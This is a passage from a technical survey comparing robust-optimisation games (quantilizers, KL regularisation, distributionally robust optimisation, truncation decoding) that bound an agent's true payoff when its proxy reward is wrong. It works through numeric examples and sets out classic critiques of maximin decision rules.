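Other papers derive decoding rules without an adversary. In *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025) look for the distribution closest to the model's, with a penalty for every token it uses. If KL divergence measures closeness, the best rule keeps the top tokens and renormalises. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive greedy decoding, temperature sampling, top-k and nucleus sampling from a single objective, the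 expected score minus a regulariser, with limits on which tokens the rule may use. Chen and colleagues had already objected that such objectives can be reverse-engineered to produce any rule, without showing why sparse distributions are good. Their own game does give a reason for sparsity, but a designer still has to choose the payoff and the distance.

Noarov and colleagues also tested other ways of redistributing the probability removed from the tail. One gives every kept token an equal share, which favours the less likely ones more than renormalising does. In open-ended writing, this method came closest to human text in perplexity and repetition. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 81% with both this method and top-k at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, it scored 80% with this method and 76% with top-k. The exact solution of the log-likelihood game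 instead shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

Researchers also disagree about whether renormalising at every step does harm. It changes the relative probabilities of whole texts, because the rule removes more probability at some steps than at others. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, find that this distortion worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity. But *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports that versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that renormalise once over whole texts did worse in most configurations. A moderate distortion may therefore help, and a game solved one step at a time can't explain why.

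*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human writers choose tokens that truncation would remove. Averaged over five open models, top-k with k = 10 removes 18% of the probability and 18.8% of the human choices. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human choices. So the models give the tail about the right total probability, contrary to what Holtzman and colleagues suggested, although they could still be wrong about individual tokens. Nature's worst case, in which a tail token is impossible, is therefore far from typical, and guarding against it removes many words that people use.

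The choice between truncation rules may matter less than the theory suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of rules or settings on GSM8K with a small Qwen3 model, and accuracy within each pair differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, also from 2026, reports that the best strength of truncation depends on the task, the length allowed and the stage of training. A single ε is therefore unlikely to suit every use.

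## What the games share, and when their values bound the true objective

The seven games differ mainly in what they assume about the error. In the table, L is the density ratio ξ/ζ, and m is the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy.

| Game | What the adversary chooses | Limit on the choice | Penalty | Safe strategy | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A non-negative cost for each action | Average under ζ at most η | η · max L | Top fraction of ζ | ζ and η |
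| Carey's problem | A gain or loss for each action | Average under ζ at least −k, gains at most c | (k + c) · max L − c | Quantilizer, closer to ζ as c grows | ζ, k and c |
| Sequential quantilization | A non-negative cost for each state | Average under the reference policy at most η | η · highest ratio of occupancy measures | Stationary policy, often randomised | Transitions, reference policy and η |
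| KL-regularised policy | A gain or loss for each action | E_ζ[exp(βC)] at most 1 | KL(ξ‖ζ)/β | ζ weighted by exp(βU) | ζ, and a β that suits the errors |
| Correlated proxy | The true reward | Correlation r with the proxy, fixed mean and variance | √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²) | L roughly linear in the proxy, cut off at zero | ζ and r |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | The distribution of outcomes | Distance from the reference distribution at most ρ | Depends on the distance, e.g. √(ρ · variance of the loss) | Decision with the lowest worst-case loss | Reference distribution, distance and ρ |
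| Text generation | The true token probabilities | Total variation from the model at most ε | About ε · max L, with the model's probabilities as ζ | Top tokens, roughly renormalised | ε at every step |

### One calculation behind the penalties

When an agent plays ξ against a cost C, its expected loss is

E_ξ[C] = E_ζ[L · C].

The penalty is the largest value of this average over the permitted costs. For sequential problems in which the adversary's limits on the reward apply to each state separately, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that policy iteration, a standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy, converges as fast as on ordinary problems.

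To find the penalty for a particular limit, we need a way to measure the size of a cost. For p ≥ 1, let

‖C‖_p = (E_ζ[|C|^p])^(1/p).

This is a *norm*. With p = 1 it is the average size of the cost, with p = 2 it is the root mean square, and as p grows it approaches the largest cost on any action. Hölder's inequality states that

E_ζ[L · C] ≤ ‖L‖_p′ · ‖C‖_p, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

and some cost always attains the limit. The norm with p′ is the *dual* of the norm with p. If the adversary must keep ‖C‖_p at or below η, the penalty is therefore η · ‖L‖_p′.

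A limit on the average error (p = 1) gives a penalty of η times the highest value of the density ratio L, as in the quantilizer game. A limit on the root-mean-square error (p = 2) gives a penalty of η · √(1 + χ²). A limit on the error at every action (p = ∞) gives a penalty of η · E_ζ[L], which equals η because L always averages 1 under ζ. This last penalty is the same for every strategy, so the agent maximises U as usual and its guarantee is lower by η.

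The correlated-proxy game also uses p = 2 but restricts the adversary in two more ways. The errors must average to zero, so only L − 1 matters, and its root mean square is √χ². The errors must also be uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit the part of L − 1 that is linear in the proxy. Removing that part reduces the root mean square to √(χ² − m²).

The limit also determines the shape of the safe strategy. At a saddle point, the adversary can't gain by moving a little cost from one action to another. An extra unit of cost on action a reduces the agent's payoff by ξ(a) and uses budget in proportion to ζ(a) · C(a)^(p−1). The ratio must be the same for every action that carries a cost, so L(a) is proportional to C(a)^(p−1). The cost lowers the highest scores to a common level v, so C(a) = max(U(a) − v, 0).

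With p = 1, L is constant above v, which gives the quantilizer's cut-off. With p = 2, L rises linearly with the score above v. If the limit is on E_ζ[exp(βC)], an extra unit of cost on action a raises that expectation in proportion to ζ(a) · exp(βC(a)), so L is proportional to exp(βC(a)), which gives the exponential weights of a KL-regularised policy.

In the example with ten equally likely actions scored from 1 to 10, suppose we bound each measure of error by 0.8, one at a time. The exponential average is (1/β) · log E_ζ[exp(βC)].

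| Measure that is at most 0.8 | Probabilities of actions 10, 9, 8 and 7 | Guarantee | True payoff if U overstates action 10 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.61, 0.33, 0.06, 0 | 7.79 | 4.68 |
| Exponential average, β = 0.5 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.15, 0.09 | 6.45 | 5.36 |
| Error at every action | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9.2 | 2 |

The guarantees of 7.79 and 9.2 are higher because they rest on stronger assumptions. An overstatement of 8 on action 10 alone averages 0.8, so it satisfies the first limit, but its root mean square is 2.53 and it violates the other three limits.

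Brekelmans and colleagues cover several of these shapes with one family of penalties, the α-divergences. The agent's weights are proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)u]^(1/(α−1)),

or zero where the bracket is negative, and u rises in a straight line with the action's score. The KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives linear weights. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the actions still in use get more equal weights, as in a quantilizer.

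Brekelmans and colleagues also point out that one policy can be consistent with several adversaries, depending on the divergence and its strength. So an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can't tell which errors the agent withstands.

In distributionally robust optimisation, nature chooses the density ratio and the agent's decision determines the loss, so the penalty measures the size of the loss. A chi-squared ball penalises the standard deviation of the loss, and a KL ball leads to an exponential average of it. The text-generation game fits this pattern only approximately, because its payoff is a logarithm.

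### A budget that is too small

If the real error exceeds the limit, the bound can fail. With a limit on a norm, we can calculate by how much. The strategy's real worst case is

E_ξ[U] − (real size of the error) · ‖L‖_p′,

so each unit missing from the budget makes the calculated guarantee too high by ‖L‖_p′. The root-mean-square strategy in the table has an expected score of 9.55 and ‖L‖₂ = 2.20. If the real root-mean-square error is 1.6 instead of 0.8, its worst case is 6.03 and not 7.79.

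Choosing the wrong measure of error can do more damage than choosing the wrong budget. A designer who assumes that no score is off by more than 0.8 expects at least 9.2, but gets 2 if all the error is on action 10. The agent's calculation doesn't reveal either mistake, though a budget that is too large only loosens the bound.

### A base distribution that is wrong or unsafe

Suppose a designer estimates the base distribution from records of human behaviour and gives each of the ten actions a probability of 0.1, but people actually take action 10 only 2% of the time. The designer has correctly judged that the average overstatement under real human behaviour is at most 0.8, so the agent plays actions 7 to 10 and calculates a guarantee of 6.5. But the adversary can put a cost of 0.8/0.02 = 40 on action 10. The agent takes that action a quarter of the time and loses 10 on average, so its real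 worst case is −1.5, well below the guarantee. If people never take action 10, the adversary can put any cost on it, and the agent's worst case has no lower bound.

Only overestimates of the base probabilities cause this failure. A designer can replace each probability with a lower confidence limit ζ_low(a) and require ξ(a) ≤ ζ_low(a)/q. If the confidence limits are right, the true density ratio stays at or below 1/q. The designer can instead define ζ as the learned model, as developers do in RLHF, and have people judge the errors in the model's output. This removes the estimation error, but the designer still needs to know how safe the model is.

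If ordinary behaviour is itself unsafe, the bound still holds but guarantees little. Suppose people cause an accident once in 1,000 decisions, each accident costs 10,000, and the proxy ignores accidents. The accidents alone make η equal to 10. The agent's best strategy is then to imitate ζ, which guarantees only 5.5 − 10 = −4.5. If the agent also has the option of doing nothing, with a payoff of zero, it should choose that instead.

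Bounds on improvement over a reference policy don't reveal this problem, because they don't depend on how good the reference policy is. In the tests where Liu and colleagues sampled many possible true rewards, the reference policy had the lowest average return of all the policies in both the traffic and pandemic tasks, so beating it there is a modest achievement.

### An adversary's problem that is only partly solved

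An agent that hasn't found its best strategy still has a valid guarantee, as long as it correctly calculates the worst case for the strategy it has. An error in calculating the worst case is more serious. If the search for the worst cost stops early, the cost it finds does less harm than the true worst one, so the calculated guarantee is too high.

Suppose the search covers only costs that spread the budget evenly over all ten actions. The expected loss is then 0.8 for every strategy, which gives an apparent guarantee of 7.7 for the quantilizer that plays 7 to 10 and 9.2 for always playing action 10. The real guarantees are 6.5 and 2. An agent that relies on this search will choose action 10, so optimising against a weak adversary favours strategies whose worst cases the search missed.

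The remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the adversary's gain instead of searching for its best move. In the quantilizer game, η times the highest density ratio is such a limit. The orchard owner's formula for a KL ball, θ · log E_P[exp(ℓ/θ)] + θρ, is another, for any θ > 0. With the earlier radius of 0.044, using θ = 20 instead of the optimal 12.3 loosens the bound from 2 to 2.14 but leaves it valid. A search limited to frost probabilities up to 0.15 would give a worst-case loss of 1.5, which is too low.

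Either method can still fail if the agent's estimate of the density ratio is too low where the real ratio is highest.

### What an average says about one draw

All these guarantees bound the expected true payoff, so a single draw can fall well below them. If the proxy overstates action 10 by 8, the quantilizer that plays 7 to 10 has true payoffs of 7, 8, 9 and 2, each with probability one quarter. The average is exactly the guaranteed 6.5.

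Repetition helps if the agent draws a policy independently each time. The standard deviation of one draw is 2.69, so the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.27. Repetition doesn't help an agent that draws a policy once and follows it for 100 steps, or one whose first bad draw ends the run.

A designer who fears a single disaster needs a limit on its probability, and the penalties differ greatly here. Take an event with a base probability of one in a million, and consider the largest probability that a strategy could give it:

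| Limit on the strategy | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2.5, as for the quantilizer | 2.5 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 3.85, as for the root-mean-square strategy | About 1 in 500 |
| KL divergence at most 0.64, as for the KL-regularised strategy | About 6 in 100 |

The strategies in the example don't go this far, because none of their density ratios exceeds 6.1. But a developer who checks only that a policy's KL divergence is 0.64 hasn't ruled out a 6% chance of the disaster.

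### Savage's ladder

Even a valid bound may be a poor guide to action. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls Wald's version of the minimax rule "utterly untenable for statistics". Suppose a person is about to use a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective.

The person can also test the ladder for free. Suppose the test always passes a sound ladder and passes a defective one only once in 1,000 times. If the person uses the ladder only if it passes, the worst case is a defective ladder, with an expected payoff of −0.999 − 0.010 = −1.009. Throwing the ladder away guarantees −1. Under the maximin rule, the person therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test result, and would do so however accurate the test was, as long as a defective ladder could pass.

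Savage's remedy was to measure each payoff against the best the person could have done in the same circumstances. By this measure, using the ladder after a pass loses at most 0.009, while throwing a sound ladder away loses 2, so the person follows the test. But Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, proves that this version can also lead the person to ignore evidence. For every payoff table with at least three states, there is some experiment whose results don't affect the minimax choice. Savage also reports Chernoff's objection that, with this measure, adding an option the person doesn't choose can change their choice among the others.

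Unlike the games in the table, the ladder example gives nature complete freedom. If the person can rule out a defect probability above 5%, using the ladder after a pass has a worst-case payoff of 0.90, and a maximin agent follows the test result. The absurd result arises because the uncertainty set includes the case where the ladder is certain to be defective. A maximin agent can use evidence if the set excludes such extremes or the designer shrinks it as evidence arrives.

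Some of Savage's other examples are harder to answer this way. Someone who wants to estimate a coin's probability of heads from 10,000 tosses would normally use the observed frequency. The minimax estimate moves that frequency slightly towards one half. This reduces the mean squared error slightly in the worst case, a fair coin, but increases it much more in likely cases. The minimax estimate's error is about 2% smaller than the frequency's when the coin is fair, but the frequency's error is about 35% smaller when the probability of heads is 0.8.

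Savage concluded that the rule is at best a rule of thumb, but he said he might use it himself when the most he could lose was small and other serious options could lose far more. He might then prefer the guarantee to a calculation based on probabilities he held only vaguely. He thought such cases were common, because a cheap observation often makes the largest possible loss small.

### Paying for robustness

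The ten-action example meets Savage's condition fairly well. Compared with maximising, playing 7 to 10 yields 1.5 less if the proxy is exactly right but raises the guarantee by 4.5.

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the designer control this trade-off. Each uncertain coefficient in its linear program can vary by a known amount, but the designer plans for only Γ of them to take their worst values at once. Suppose someone loads a truck with 100 parcels that each weigh 10 kg, give or take 1 kg. Planning for every parcel to be overweight leaves 100 kg of capacity unused, while planning for 30 overweight parcels leaves 30 kg. If the errors are independent and symmetric, Bertsimas and Sim's bound on the chance of overloading is exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. With Γ = 30 and n = 100, this is about 1.1%.

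Stochastic optimisation starts from a probability distribution, as Bertsimas (2011) and two co-authors note, but robust optimisation doesn't need one to state its problem. Yet the figure of 1.1% depends on a probabilistic assumption, and so does any uncertainty set that a designer sizes from data. If a faulty scale makes every parcel 1 kg heavier than recorded, the truck is 70 kg over its limit. Proxy errors often share a cause in this way, so a designer needs evidence that the errors are independent before using such a small budget.

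### Can a rational agent be averse to ambiguity?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people who rank options by their minimum expected payoff commit themselves to irrational behaviour when they make a series of choices. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), contains the examples in full. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio, so a bet that pays 10 on red or yellow has an expected payoff of 6.67 whatever the ratio.

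Suppose the person will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, may switch the bet from red to black. If it isn't yellow, they know only that the probability of black is between 1/3 and 1, and that of red between 0 and 2/3. Black has the better worst case, so they switch. But planning to switch means holding a bet that pays on black or yellow, which is worth only 3.33 at the outset. Someone who foresees the switch would therefore pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

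Committing to the original plan prevents the switch but has another odd result. Suppose the person can pay a fee for a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow, and will choose between betting on black and red if it isn't. They pay a fee of 3 and later choose red, but refuse a fee of 4 and later choose black. By the time they choose, the fee is in the past and the two bets are otherwise the same, so a sunk cost has changed their decision.

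These examples are a serious problem for maximin as a theory of rational preference. They matter less for an agent that only wants a lower bound, because the proof of the bound uses none of the axioms about preferences. But the urn example shows that if such an agent recalculates after each new piece of information, its original guarantee can fall by half.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is rational when someone else can manipulate the odds or knows more about them. They suggest that people carry this habit into experiments where it doesn't apply. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it.

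In reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of these criticisms don't apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor way to understand why reasonable people might be cautious. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. A designer with no defensible prior over the proxy's errors has this problem, although choosing an error budget also requires a judgement.

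### Which uncertainties the adversary controls

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that maximin behaviour can lead someone to accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. He also worries that economists who used minimax methods for monetary policy applied them to minor uncertainties. They let an adversary vary the coefficients of a model while assuming they knew the economy's long-run behaviour. In his view, the larger unknowns were whether inflation affects output in the long run and how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral.

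His simplest example shows how much can depend on where the uncertainty enters. A policymaker chooses x to bring a·x close to a target y, where a has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The best choice is x = 0.8y, or 8 for a target of 10. If the policymaker instead assumes that x = 10 is right for the usual target of 10, and applies the uncertainty only to departures from that choice, x stays at 10. This second analysis allows for the same uncertainty about a but leaves out its main effect.

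The same thing can happen in any of the games. A designer might measure η to two decimal places under last year's behaviour without asking whether people will behave the same way next year. The agent's guarantee would then be exact for the errors the designer measured but would not cover a change in behaviour.

Sims would keep minimax calculations as a way of assessing uncertainty. A minimax rule is the best response to some prior, so a policymaker can work out that prior and reject the rule if the prior makes no sense. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, worked out such a prior for four models that the European Central Bank used. Full insurance against the worst of the four reduced expected performance only moderately, but the prior that would justify it strongly favoured a single model. A policymaker who thinks that model unlikely has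 a reason to insure less.
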